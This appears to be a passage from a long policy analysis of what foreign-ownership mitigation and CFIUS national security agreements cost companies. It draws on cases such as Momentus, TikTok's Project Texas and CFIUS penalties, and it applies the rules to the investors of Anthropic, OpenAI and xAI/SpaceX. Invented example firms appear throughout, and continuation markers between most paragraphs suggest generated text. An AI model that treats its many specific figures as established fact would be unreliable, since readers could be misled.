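At a small company, the recurring costs of separation and of the board could be about the same. Three outside directors at private-company rates would cost Ostrell $105,000 to $225,000 a year, and its extra support services would cost $99,000 to $165,000. Which is more expensive overall therefore depends on the one-off cost of separation. If Ostrell had to replace all its shared services, a one-off cost of about $300,000, or 1.5% of its sales, would make separation more expensive than even a board paid at the top of that range. Moving 100 people to new systems and dividing an office could plausibly cost that much.

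The reverse is probably true for Larkmoor. It must pay its directors regardless of which systems it uses, but its separate email and payroll may cost no more than it spent before Brattvik arrived.

At a large company, separating services from the owner can cost more than paying the proxy holders, because the number of email accounts grows with the business while the number of directors hardly changes. DRS paid its five proxy holders about $1.45 million in 2025, on revenue of roughly $3.5 billion. A hypothetical company of that size might rely on its parent for support services worth 3% of revenue, or $105 million a year. If separation raised the cost of those services by just 1.4%, the increase would exceed the proxy holders' pay. At Roland Berger's average of 11%, the increase would be about $11.6 million, eight times their pay.

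Separation therefore likely costs more than board pay at large companies that were closely tied to their parents, but probably not at companies that were already independent, and the answer for small companies is uncertain. The evidence that separation costs more is much weaker than the evidence on directors' pay, which comes from audited companies' public filings. Mondaq and Brower and Capito support the view that separation is expensive but give no amounts, and the only percentages come from companies that had no security agreement. DCSA could test the claim by comparing the replacement costs companies report in their affiliated operations plans with the directors' pay terms it already receives.

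## What national security agreements have cost technology companies

A technology company can face mitigation costs even if it handles no classified information. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, can require a company and its investors to sign a national security agreement if it finds that an investment threatens national security. The agreement is a contract that sets security conditions. In 2024 the law firm Cooley estimated that compliance can cost $1 million or more a year when the agreement requires an outside monitor or auditor.

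Actual spending varies widely. Momentus, a small space company, spent at least $1.1 million on compliance in 2023, more than a third of its revenue. TikTok reportedly spent $1.5 billion on a program to protect its American users' data, but the government rejected the program.

### How these agreements differ from FOCI mitigation

Suppose Larkmoor sold its sonar software only to fishing fleets. It would have no classified contracts, so it would need no facility clearance or FOCI mitigation instrument. CFIUS could still review Brattvik's purchase of the company, because CFIUS's authority depends on the investment, not on what the company sells to the government.

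CFIUS can also examine investments that closed long ago. According to Cooley's *As CFIUS Announces Significant Penalties, Companies and Investors Confront a Shift*, CFIUS opened inquiries into 396 deals that nobody had reported to it between 2020 and 2023, and 60 of them led to a formal filing. A company may therefore have to pay for mitigation years after spending the investor's money.

CFIUS says the law lets it use mitigation only if other laws don't deal adequately with the risk and the measures would resolve it in a way that officials can verify and enforce. The Treasury and at least one other interested agency, such as the Defense Department, oversee compliance, whereas a cleared contractor mostly deals with DCSA alone.

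An agreement can create several new roles. A security officer manages day-to-day compliance, and a security director or observer represents the government's concerns on the board. An outside monitor tracks the company's compliance, and an outside auditor checks it periodically. CFIUS can also make the foreign investor completely passive by having a proxy holder or voting trustee represent it, which would add another fee like the ones cleared contractors pay their proxy holders.

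The two systems differ in cost mainly because of outside monitors and auditors. Under FOCI mitigation, government employees carry out the security reviews at taxpayers' expense. Under a national security agreement, the company may have to hire private firms to do much of the checking. Larkmoor would then pay its own staff to follow the rules, a monitor to watch them, and an auditor to test the results.

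### What monitors and auditors cost

Cooley published the clearest estimate, $1 million or more a year for agreements with a monitor, an auditor or both. The firm didn't explain how it reached that figure or break it down into fees, wages and systems. Cooley also advises start-ups on these deals and was arguing that CFIUS had become too burdensome, so it had some reason to choose a high number.

Cooley's argument about small companies is persuasive even if its number is rough. CFIUS used to tailor each agreement to the deal, but Cooley reported that the committee had moved to standard templates and was reluctant to change them. A start-up raising venture capital could therefore receive the same terms as a Fortune 100 company. An expense of $1 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 20% for one with $5 million.

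Steve Klemencic, a consultant who has served as a government-approved monitor or auditor at several companies, divided the costs into two groups in Foreign Investment Watch's *Exploring the costs associated with CFIUS mitigation and compliance* (2022):

- **Implementation costs** pay for putting the measures in place, such as new cybersecurity and data-protection systems, physical security and changes to business operations.
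- **Compliance costs** include the outside monitor and auditor.

Most implementation costs would count as set-up costs or separation measures in the formula for FOCI mitigation. Fees for the monitor and auditor belong under outside audits, a cost that is small or absent at many cleared contractors. Klemencic did not classify the security officer's salary as either implementation or compliance, but it recurs every year and so fits better with compliance.

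Klemencic described what drives costs but gave no dollar amounts. Moving American customers' data to a US-owned storage company can be expensive, because the outside firm must also control access to the data. Physical security usually costs little, unless a company that relies on simple locks turns out to be near a sensitive government site. Companies push monitors and auditors to keep their fees down because implementing the agreement has already cost so much.

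According to Foreign Investment Watch, some costs surprise companies, usually because the deal's negotiators didn't explain the terms to the company's leaders, the leaders didn't understand them, or a breach led to an investigation. Klemencic found CFIUS willing to consider a cheaper way of reaching the same goal, but warned that CFIUS would not renegotiate a signed agreement. A company should therefore ask the people who will run the new systems to estimate what those systems will cost before it signs.

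### Momentus, 2021 to 2024

Momentus, based in San Jose, California, builds vehicles that carry satellites from a rocket to their final orbits. In early 2021 it was preparing to list its shares when the Defense Department raised concerns about its foreign ownership, including the stake held by its Russian co-founder, Mikhail Kokorich. In May the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused to approve the company's payload for a June launch, finding that the launch would jeopardize national security. On June 8 Momentus and its co-founders signed a national security agreement with the government.

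The co-founders had to sell all their shares and did so by the end of that month. But the agreement stayed in force until January 2024, so Momentus paid for security measures for two and a half years after the foreign owners had left.

According to Momentus' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2022, the agreement required the company to hire a full-time security officer, an independent monitor and an independent auditor, who checked compliance every quarter. Momentus also had to write plans for security, communications and audits. A government-approved security director joined the board and was the only member of its security committee. This director could dismiss any employee and block any contract that seemed likely to breach the agreement.

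The security director also drew up the yearly budget for compliance services, so Momentus couldn't fully control its compliance costs. The company warned investors that the director might insist on an expensive data system even if it caused the company serious financial hardship.

Momentus never published the agreement's total cost, but its annual reports contain three useful figures. Overhead here means selling, general and administrative expenses.

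| Year | Revenue | Overhead | Disclosed spending | What the spending includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $330,000 | $48.9 million | $7.5 million | Legal costs of the CFIUS review, the agreement and a separate securities case |
| 2022 | $299,000 | $49.8 million | $1.7 million | The same |
| 2023 | $3.1 million | $36.1 million | At least $1.1 million | Compliance with the agreement only |

Some of the legal costs in the first two rows are unrelated to foreign ownership. In 2021 Momentus settled Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had violated antifraud rules, and it did not separate its lawyers' work on that case from their work on the agreement. The $7.5 million was 15% of overhead and almost 23 times revenue, but only an unknown part of it was for mitigation. The SEC's $7 million fine is not in the table.

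Momentus's legal spending on these matters fell from $0.8 million in the first quarter of 2022 to $0.1 million in the first quarter of 2023, according to the company. The drop suggests that the legal work was mostly a set-up cost.

The $1.7 million for 2022 probably understates what the agreement cost that year, because the work was moving from lawyers to other advisers. Momentus reported that its legal spending fell by $2.5 million while its other professional fees rose by $5 million, as its work on the agreement and the SEC case "shifted from legal proceedings to compliance". It paid $12.7 million for non-legal professional services in 2022, but that sum also covers accounting, business development and securities compliance, so it is far too high to use as an estimate of the agreement's cost.

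The figure for 2023 is the most useful, although Momentus disclosed it only indirectly. Momentus (2025) reported spending $1.1 million less on compliance with the agreement in 2024 than in 2023, so it spent at least $1.1 million in 2023. The true amount may not be much higher, since the agreement was in force for only the first month of 2024. At $1.1 million, compliance spending equaled 36% of revenue but only 3% of overhead. The share of overhead gives a better idea of the burden, because the company was still testing its product and was funded by investors.

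The $1.1 million probably doesn't include the security officer's salary, because Momentus listed payroll savings separately. Adding one full-time officer at the Pentagon's rate of about $138,000 a year, including overhead, would bring the total to about $1.24 million. That total supports Cooley's estimate for an agreement with both a monitor and an auditor, though it is only one case.

If compliance cost $1.1 million a year throughout the agreement's 32 months, the total would be about $2.9 million. The legal costs Momentus disclosed from 2021 to early 2023 add another $9.3 million. The agreement therefore cost roughly $3 million to $12 million before staff wages, depending on how much of the legal work concerned the SEC. The first year of compliance may well have cost more than later ones, which would raise both ends of the range.

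### The founders' shares and the lost launches

Buying out the co-founders cost Momentus far more than compliance did. The company paid them $40 million after its stock market listing, or about 16% of the $247.3 million the listing raised before expenses. It owed them another $10 million once it had raised a little more money. In February 2023, it sold new shares and warrants for $10 million and used all the net proceeds to pay them.

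This $50 million doesn't belong in the yearly cost formula, because Momentus received its own shares in return. But the purchase still used cash that a young company could have spent on engineers, so anyone planning for an agreement that forces investors out should budget for it separately.

Momentus also lost business. It made no launches in 2021 and refunded $1.4 million to customers that year. The value of its signed orders and options fell from $86 million in March 2021 to $33 million in February 2023, as customers tired of delays canceled their contracts. These are indirect losses, and foreign ownership caused only some of them. The FAA refused the June 2021 launch on national security grounds, but the company's technology was also unproven, and its first vehicle had power and communication faults when it flew in May 2022.

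Despite these costs, the agreement allowed Momentus to keep operating. In the shareholder letter in the company's *2021 A Foundational Year*, chief executive John Rood called the signing "a core component" of its ability to go public. Momentus was also upgrading its information systems and spacecraft ground control as part of the agreement. When the agreement ended, Momentus (2024) reported that it had completely reviewed its export controls and had built up its business procedures much faster than a typical young company.

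An American-owned space company would also have needed export controls and secure ground stations, although perhaps not so soon. Part of what Momentus spent on systems is therefore not an incremental cost of its national security agreement. The fees for the monitor and the auditor probably are incremental, because Momentus needed them only to satisfy the government.

### TikTok's data-security program

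TikTok's reported spending was more than a hundred times larger. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, faced two orders from President Trump in the summer of 2020, one banning the app and one requiring ByteDance to sell it. TikTok developed its security program, Project Texas, in response, according to Perault, in *Project Texas*, an account of a briefing by the company's executives. (Perault directed a university center that had received money from TikTok.)

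The proposed agreement was meant to let ByteDance keep TikTok while an American company guarded the data. TikTok created a unit, US Data Security (USDS), to manage access to American users' data, monitor the platform's security and moderate content. According to the national security site Lawfare, the unit was physically separate from the rest of TikTok and had about 700 employees in January 2023. They had to be US citizens or green card holders. Under the agreement, the government could run checks on candidates and reject them. The technology company Oracle would store the data on its own servers.

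The published totals differ in date and probably in what they include:

- Tubefilter's *TikTok has reportedly spent $1.5 billion to set up the team* (2022) put the spending at $1.5 billion by December 2022.
- Fortune (2024) also described the program as a $1.5 billion plan.
- A news article reposted on the site techyes, techyes' *Tiktok v garland creators brief first amendment*, put it at $2 billion.
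- Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported that TikTok and Oracle together had spent "several years and billions of dollars" on it.

None of these figures is audited, and none lists systems, staff and payments to Oracle separately. Unlike Momentus, TikTok had no listed shares in the United States and didn't have to publish accounts there. It also had a reason to emphasize its spending, because it was trying to persuade officials and judges that it took the risk seriously.

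These are totals to date, not yearly costs, but the number of employees allows a rough estimate of yearly staffing costs. At the Pentagon's rate of $138,000 per full-time post, 700 people would cost about $96 million a year. Engineers at a large technology company usually earn much more than a mid-grade federal employee, so the true figure was probably higher. But TikTok would have needed security staff and content moderators under any owner, so only some of these wages were an added cost. The estimate also leaves out what TikTok paid Oracle.

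Spreading the set-up cost over time gives a much larger number. If the $1.5 billion paid for about three years of use, from the end of 2022 until new owners took over in January 2026, the systems cost around $500 million a year. This assumes that the new owners got no further use out of them, which is unlikely.

CFIUS never signed the agreement. TikTok carried out much of the plan voluntarily while it negotiated, but in March 2023, according to techyes, CFIUS took the position that ByteDance had to sell. The Justice Department later defended that position in court. According to Fortune, the department cited data transfers over Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, to explain why officials did not think Project Texas was enough. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of the app in the United States or face a ban.

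By January 2026 a joint venture had taken over the American business. Fortune (2026) reported that ByteDance would hold just under 20%. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake, and MGX, an Emirati fund that also invests in AI companies, would each hold 15%. Oracle had also been ByteDance's partner in Project Texas, so some of that work may have survived. The program's old website now redirects to the joint venture.

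Trump postponed enforcement of the 2024 law when he returned to office. A lawsuit over that decision and later ones could in theory cost the new company billions of dollars and might force the parties to renegotiate the sale, according to Axios' *TikTok lawsuit* (2026).

TikTok's spending is a poor guide to what an ordinary technology company would pay, because TikTok had an enormous number of American users, a parent company in a country that the US government treats as an adversary, and a product that many officials feared could spread propaganda. But the case shows how much a company can lose by building security measures before the government has agreed to them. A company with less money could limit that risk by building in stages, starting with systems it would want regardless of who owned it.

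### What a breach costs

Breaking an agreement can cost much more than complying with it. In 2024 CFIUS announced six penalties, after imposing only two in nearly 50 years. Five of the six were for breaching national security agreements, Cooley reported.

| Year | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent and report unauthorized access to sensitive data | $60 million |
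| 2024 | A company's majority shareholders engineered the removal of all its independent directors | $8.5 million |
| 2023 | A company twice failed to keep a notice about its foreign ownership on its website | $990,000 |
| 2023 | A foreign buyer missed the deadline for selling its stake | $200,000 |
| 2023 | Another foreign buyer missed such a deadline | $100,000 |

The sixth penalty, $1.25 million, punished forged documents and false statements in a filing.

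T-Mobile's agreement dated from its merger with Sprint, another mobile phone company. Its $60 million penalty, the largest in the committee's history, equals 60 years of compliance at Cooley's rate of $1 million a year. T-Mobile is so large that its own compliance must cost far more than that, so the comparison better illustrates the risk to smaller companies, which could not survive such a fine.

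The $8.5 million penalty was for removing a company's independent directors without the government's consent. Their removal left the company without a security director, and its board's security committee stopped functioning. CFIUS did not name the company, but Cooley believed it was TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks. The penalty would cover almost 38 years of pay for three directors at $75,000 a year each, the top private-company rate.

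The website penalty may worry compliance staff more. A missing notice cost the company nearly $1 million, partly because managers were involved and the company had no proper procedures or training. Before Congress changed the law in 2018, CFIUS could punish a breach only if it was intentional or grossly negligent. It can now fine a company for any violation of a material term.

Penalties are still rare. There were 246 active agreements at the end of 2023, so five penalties over roughly two years means that about 1% of agreements led to a fine each year. The $69.8 million in fines averages about $142,000 per agreement per year, or about $20,000 without T-Mobile's fine. A typical company would therefore spend far more on its monitor than it should expect to lose in fines, although fines may be rare partly because monitors catch problems early.

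A company can also agree in advance to the damages it would owe for a breach. Momentus's agreement allowed the government to claim $100,000 a day, up to $1 million per breach, which was more than three times the company's 2022 revenue. Momentus had to report a violation within 24 hours of discovering it.

When Cooley wrote, CFIUS could fine a company up to $250,000 or the value of the deal for each violation, whichever was greater. The Treasury had proposed raising the first amount to $5 million, and did so in November 2024. The change matters most for small investments. For a start-up that raised $2 million from a foreign fund, the maximum fine for each violation rose from $2 million to $5 million.

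### The turn against open-ended agreements

CFIUS was using these agreements more often in 2023. According to Cooley, it adopted mitigation measures in 43 cases that year, about 18% of the notices it received. Parties sometimes withdraw a notice and file it again, and counting each deal only once raises the share to 23%. About a fifth of all active agreements dated from 2023.

In February 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy memorandum, which directed the government to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries, including China and Russia. He also wanted agreements in general to consist of concrete steps that a company could finish within a set time, rather than permanent and expensive obligations. Investors from allied countries were to get faster reviews.

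The policy suggests that there will be fewer agreements, and fewer inspections as existing agreements end. An end date would save companies more than a reduction in inspections would. Officials made 43 site visits in 2023, or about one for every six agreements, so the average company could expect a visit once every six years. Most of the yearly cost comes from the monitor, the auditor and the security officer, whom the company must keep paying between visits. At $1 million a year, an agreement costs $2.5 million if it lasts two and a half years and $10 million if it lasts ten.

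Momentus had an agreement close to the new model before the policy existed. CFIUS released the company after outside experts confirmed that it had completed a list of tasks. This approach works best when the risk can end, for example because the foreign owners sell their shares. If a foreign investor keeps a large stake and could still try to obtain sensitive data in the tenth year, a two-year agreement would save the company money but might leave the government with less protection.

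Fewer agreements may not lower costs for investors from adversary countries. If CFIUS can no longer accept long-term monitoring as a condition of approval, it may block the investment or order the investor to sell. ByteDance offered to pay for permanent monitoring of TikTok but ended up with less than a fifth of the American business.

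## Which AI developers have large foreign investors, and which rules would apply

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all taken money from foreign investors, including sovereign funds, which invest for governments. No foreign investor appears to control any of the three or hold a seat on its board. If they do classified work, DCSA would therefore probably require a board resolution at most, the lightest of the five instruments. But an investor that supplies much of a developer's money or computing power may have more influence than its votes give it, and a board resolution does little to limit that influence.

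### Anthropic's investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a lot about its ownership when it listed its shares in November 2026. Amazon then owned 14.6% and Google owned 13.4% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Both are American companies, so neither stake counts as foreign ownership.

The most prominent foreign investor is GIC, a sovereign fund of Singapore. Anthropic (2025) named GIC among the significant investors in its $13 billion funding round in September 2025. GIC and the American firm Coatue then led Anthropic's $30 billion Series G round in February 2026, according to *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list published by KSL.

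GIC probably owns a few percent of Anthropic, counting what it bought in 2025, though the list doesn't give the size of its stake. Series G valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and all the investors in that round together got about 7.9% of the company. GIC got less than that, because Coatue, ICONIQ, Sequoia and others also invested. In May 2026 Anthropic sold another $65 billion of shares at a valuation of $965 billion, which reduced every existing holder's percentage by about 7%.

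Gulf funds have invested too. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the September 2025 round, and MGX, the Emirati fund that also owns part of TikTok's American business, helped lead Series G. Several Asian chipmakers are both shareholders and suppliers. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix took part in the May 2026 round, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by the investment platform Augment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, bought non-voting shares at the listing.

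Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of this stock. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, which left $6 billion for TSMC and four American companies. TSMC's stake must therefore be less than 0.4% of the company, which is worth $1.5 trillion.

None of these investors can outvote the founders. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders organized has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. If Amazon's and Google's shares were the only non-voting stock, a foreign fund with 5% of all shares would have about 3.5% of the votes.

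Non-voting shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A foreign fund that bought Amazon's entire 14.6% stake would therefore gain votes that Amazon never had, but on the same assumption those votes would be only about 8% of the total.

This structure resembles a proxy agreement in that the people who put up most of the money don't choose most of the directors. But it isn't a substitute for one, because DCSA doesn't approve the trustees or require them to hold clearances, and Anthropic created the trust to protect its public mission, not classified information. DCSA would also want to know the citizenship of the founders and trustees, because a foreign citizen with power over the board could create FOCI without owning many shares.

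### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the largest known foreign shareholder of the three. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11% of OpenAI. SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion, so its stake has probably changed. MGX has also been a shareholder since 2024.

SoftBank's shares don't give it the power to choose directors. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's whole board. SoftBank may still have negotiated other rights, such as access to information or a say over particular transactions. DCSA would look for these in the shareholder agreements and side letters.

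OpenAI's foreign ties include commercial agreements as well as shareholdings. SoftBank, a shareholder, is also a source of computing capacity through Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI announced in January 2025. SoftBank took responsibility for financing Stargate, and MGX is also a partner. OpenAI also agreed to use a large data center campus that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi.

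More information about ownership may become public. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 but had not decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company that lists in the United States must name the holders of more than 5% of its voting stock. DCSA's disclosure form also covers non-voting shares.

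### xAI and its parent, SpaceX

xAI, which makes the Grok models, merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and its investors became SpaceX shareholders. They included the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and the Saudi investment company Kingdom Holding, all of which xAI had named as investors in December 2024. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, announced that it had put $3 billion into xAI shortly before the merger. The merger reportedly valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. At that price Humain's stake would be about 0.24%.

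Musk controls SpaceX. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one class of shares has ten votes per share and elects a majority of the board. Musk owns most of that class, and SpaceX expected him to have about 82% of all votes after its listing.

SpaceX's smaller investors have attracted more attention. Investors in China secretly acquired stakes while the company was still private, according to *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026). One of these investors had ties to Chinese military contractors. ProPublica, the news organization that published the report, had to go to court for the information. An entity linked to the Qatari royal family also bought a stake, according to National Memo's version of the story, *Chinese Investor With Military Links Secretly Acquired SpaceX IPO Stake* (2026).

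A disclosure system based on percentages can miss such stakes. At SpaceX, a stake that reached the 5% threshold on DCSA's form would cost tens of billions of dollars, so a hostile investor could spend $1 billion and stay far below it. The investor would have almost no votes, but it might receive financial reports or meet executives if it had bought its shares privately.

By June 2026, some American AI companies preparing to sell shares, including SpaceX, were excluding Chinese investors, according to sources quoted in The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (2026). Refusing a foreign investor is far cheaper than mitigating its ownership if other buyers will pay the same price. But refusing new investors doesn't remove existing ones, and after a listing anyone can buy shares on the open market.

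### Who does classified work

FOCI mitigation applies only to companies that have a facility clearance or want one. SpaceX, which got about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from federal agencies, clearly has one. Its *S-1/A*, a later version of its listing document, states that some of its government contracts require facility clearances, so SpaceX must already have reported its foreign interests to DCSA. The clearances may cover only its rocket and satellite businesses, since a company can keep its AI staff away from classified work.

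Anthropic has described itself as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Neither deployment proves that the developer has a facility clearance. A cleared cloud provider can install and run a model on a classified network. If none of the developer's employees sees the questions or answers, the developer may not need a clearance. It would need one if its engineers had to repair the system on site or train the model on classified documents. Military customers are likely to want that help, so the developers that sell most to the Pentagon are the most likely to need clearances.

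The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. As long as a company has no classified work and isn't seeking any, DCSA has no reason to require mitigation, so a mitigation instrument costs the company nothing.

### Which instrument would follow

The table applies DCSA's triggers to the known facts. It assumes that each developer holds a facility clearance or applies for one.

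| Developer | Main known foreign investors | Votes and board seats | Likely instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Asian chipmakers | Founders have 50.1% of most votes, and a trust elects most directors | None, or a board resolution |
| OpenAI | SoftBank (about 11% at the end of 2025), MGX | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Board resolution, possibly the "special" kind |
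| SpaceX, including xAI | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Humain, Kingdom Holding | Musk has about 82% of the votes | None, or a board resolution |

OpenAI is the AI developer that most closely matches DCSA's example for a board resolution, a company with a 10% shareholder. SoftBank's role in financing OpenAI's data centers is an operational tie that might lead the agency to prefer the special version of the resolution.

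The results for Anthropic and SpaceX depend on how DCSA weighs several small stakes. Three sovereign funds with 2% each have no more power than one fund with 6%, unless they act together. But DCSA also considers government ownership, so a foreign government's small stake can matter more than a private pension fund's larger one.

A board seat would affect which rules apply more than another few billion dollars of investment would. If OpenAI gave SoftBank the right to appoint one director, OpenAI would probably need a security control agreement. The case of a board observer is less clear. An observer can't vote but hears the same discussions as the directors, so DCSA could reasonably ask for limits on what the observer may hear.

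A developer would need an SSA or proxy agreement only if a foreign investor gained effective control, which would be a drastic change at any of the three companies. If SoftBank controlled a developer under an SSA, the developer would also need a national interest determination before it could work with Top Secret information, because Japan is outside the national technology and industrial base. The same would apply to owners from Singapore and the Gulf states, but not to British or Australian owners.

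### What the government has done so far

The best-documented government action against one of these developers came in March 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The law behind the declaration had previously targeted foreign companies such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors. In court, the Pentagon cited a breakdown of trust with Anthropic and the opaque, fast-changing nature of AI models, MLex reported. Buying out Anthropic's foreign shareholders would not resolve either concern.

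In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and the company took the models offline. The order didn't restrict foreign ownership, but it suggests that officials may worry more about foreigners using a powerful model than about foreigners owning shares in its developer.

CFIUS can act even if a developer does no classified work. It can review a minority investment, even a small one, in a company with critical technology or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to private technical information, or a role in important decisions about the technology or data. It generally can't review a passive investment.

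A sovereign fund that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government must also notify CFIUS before buying 25% or more of the votes in such a company. No known stake in the three developers comes near 25%. Some smaller investments require notice too, because the company's technology needs an export license for the investor's country.

In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a small AI chip developer backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The law keeps CFIUS reviews confidential, so the committee could have reviewed and cleared an investment in one of the big developers without telling the public.

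### Would the proposed procurement rule reach the developers?

The Pentagon's May 2026 proposal covers unclassified contracts, so it could apply to a developer with no clearance. Whether it would apply to a particular AI contract depends on what the developer is selling.

If the Pentagon bought 50,000 ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, the commercial exemption would apply regardless of the total price, because the subscriptions are a commercial service. The exemption can also cover a commercial product with minor changes for the government, such as a different login system. A model built specially to plan military operations would be much harder to describe as commercial.

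A national security concern or a risk to sensitive data, systems or processes is enough to override the exemption, according to Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule*. An AI service that reads military email or writes code for military networks could easily meet that test. The exemption would give the developers some protection, but they couldn't count on keeping it.

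Some of the largest AI deals might also be exempt from the proposed rule because of the type of agreement used. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction agreement", a type of deal for prototypes that falls outside most of the procurement regulations. The rule would amend those regulations, so it might not apply to such an agreement unless the Pentagon wrote similar terms into it.

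The rule can also cover a developer working as a subcontractor, for example if a defense company paid it $6 million for a specially built AI model in a weapons program. The developer could win the work while still under FOCI if it had agreed to the mitigation DCSA wanted.

The rule would first require Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose their foreign ownership. Given the ownership described above, mitigation would probably be light even if the rule applied in full.

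### Influence without votes

Anthropic has become more open to money from Gulf sovereign funds. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought about $500 million of the shares. In July 2025 Wired obtained a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. Amodei disliked enriching authoritarian governments but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without their money. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the funds no control.

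By the time GIC led Anthropic's Series G in 2026, the company was presenting the investment simply as a way to pay for research and infrastructure. OpenAI has been more positive about the Gulf from the start. When it announced the Abu Dhabi data center in May 2025, it stressed that it had worked closely with the US government and described the project as a way to spread American-led AI.

The case for light mitigation is that a passive minority investor has little power over the company. It can't appoint directors, see the models' code or order an engineer to hand anything over. If it threatens to sell its shares, someone else can buy them. Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, according to Lichtenberg, or 2.7 times as much as its entire Series G round. A company that can raise that much from the public doesn't need to do favors for one sovereign fund. Heavy restrictions on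 such a fund would add costs without blocking any access it would otherwise have.

One objection to this view is that Anthropic's American partners have a great deal of leverage over it, even without votes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft produced about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own computing needs first and could learn things that helped their competing products.

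Financing can carry conditions too. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and the chip company Broadcom holds $42 billion of notes, at 9% interest, that help pay for Anthropic's chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic also has $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. If a foreign government's fund were in Google's or Broadcom's position, few security officials would be reassured by its lack of voting rights.

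Amodei conceded part of this argument in the 2025 message, where he worried that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power and make their other requests harder to refuse. He proposed taking what money was available without conditions and refusing if the investors later asked for anything in return. Refusing is easier for a company with several sources of capital than for one partway through a data center project financed by a single investor.

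The critics are right about the risk, and the legal definition of FOCI supports them because it includes indirect power even if it has never been used. But most mitigation instruments are designed for shareholders, and much of this influence doesn't come from shares. TSMC, the clearest example, owns less than 0.4% of Anthropic and has no votes, yet the whole industry depends on its factories. Selling the stake wouldn't reduce TSMC's leverage over Anthropic, and neither would appointing an outside director or a proxy holder.

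Officials have other tools for this kind of dependence, such as asking a company to keep its classified work on computers that the investor doesn't finance. For OpenAI, the choice would depend on how quickly it could replace SoftBank's money if SoftBank stopped paying for data centers. A board resolution is probably enough if OpenAI could do that in a few weeks. If it would have to halt construction for a year, DCSA would have good reason to demand a second source of financing, which could cost far more than a board full of outside directors.

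## What comparable mitigation would cost an AI developer

Mitigation would cost Anthropic roughly $1 million to $9 million a year if a foreign investor with a minority stake joined its board, and about $1.7 million to $27 million if a foreign owner controlled the company. Even the highest figure is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual spending, but mitigation for a foreign investor's board seat could be very expensive for a 50-person start-up.

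These estimates combine published unit costs with many assumptions. They also leave out the two things that could make mitigation far more expensive: an investor that supplies the developer's data centers, and a government that wants the developer to guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) as if they were classified.

Anthropic is the example because it has published more about its finances than its rivals. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That is close to the 5,000 at Tarnbrook, the invented electronics company, so Tarnbrook's compliance hours are a reasonable starting point. The three cases assume Anthropic has a facility clearance. The second and third are hypothetical.

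The low estimates use the Pentagon's labor rate of $66.23 an hour, published in the Federal Register. The high estimates mostly assume $200 an hour, or $416,000 for a full-time post, because AI companies' engineers and lawyers cost much more than mid-grade federal employees. Every line includes only added spending.

### A passive minority stake

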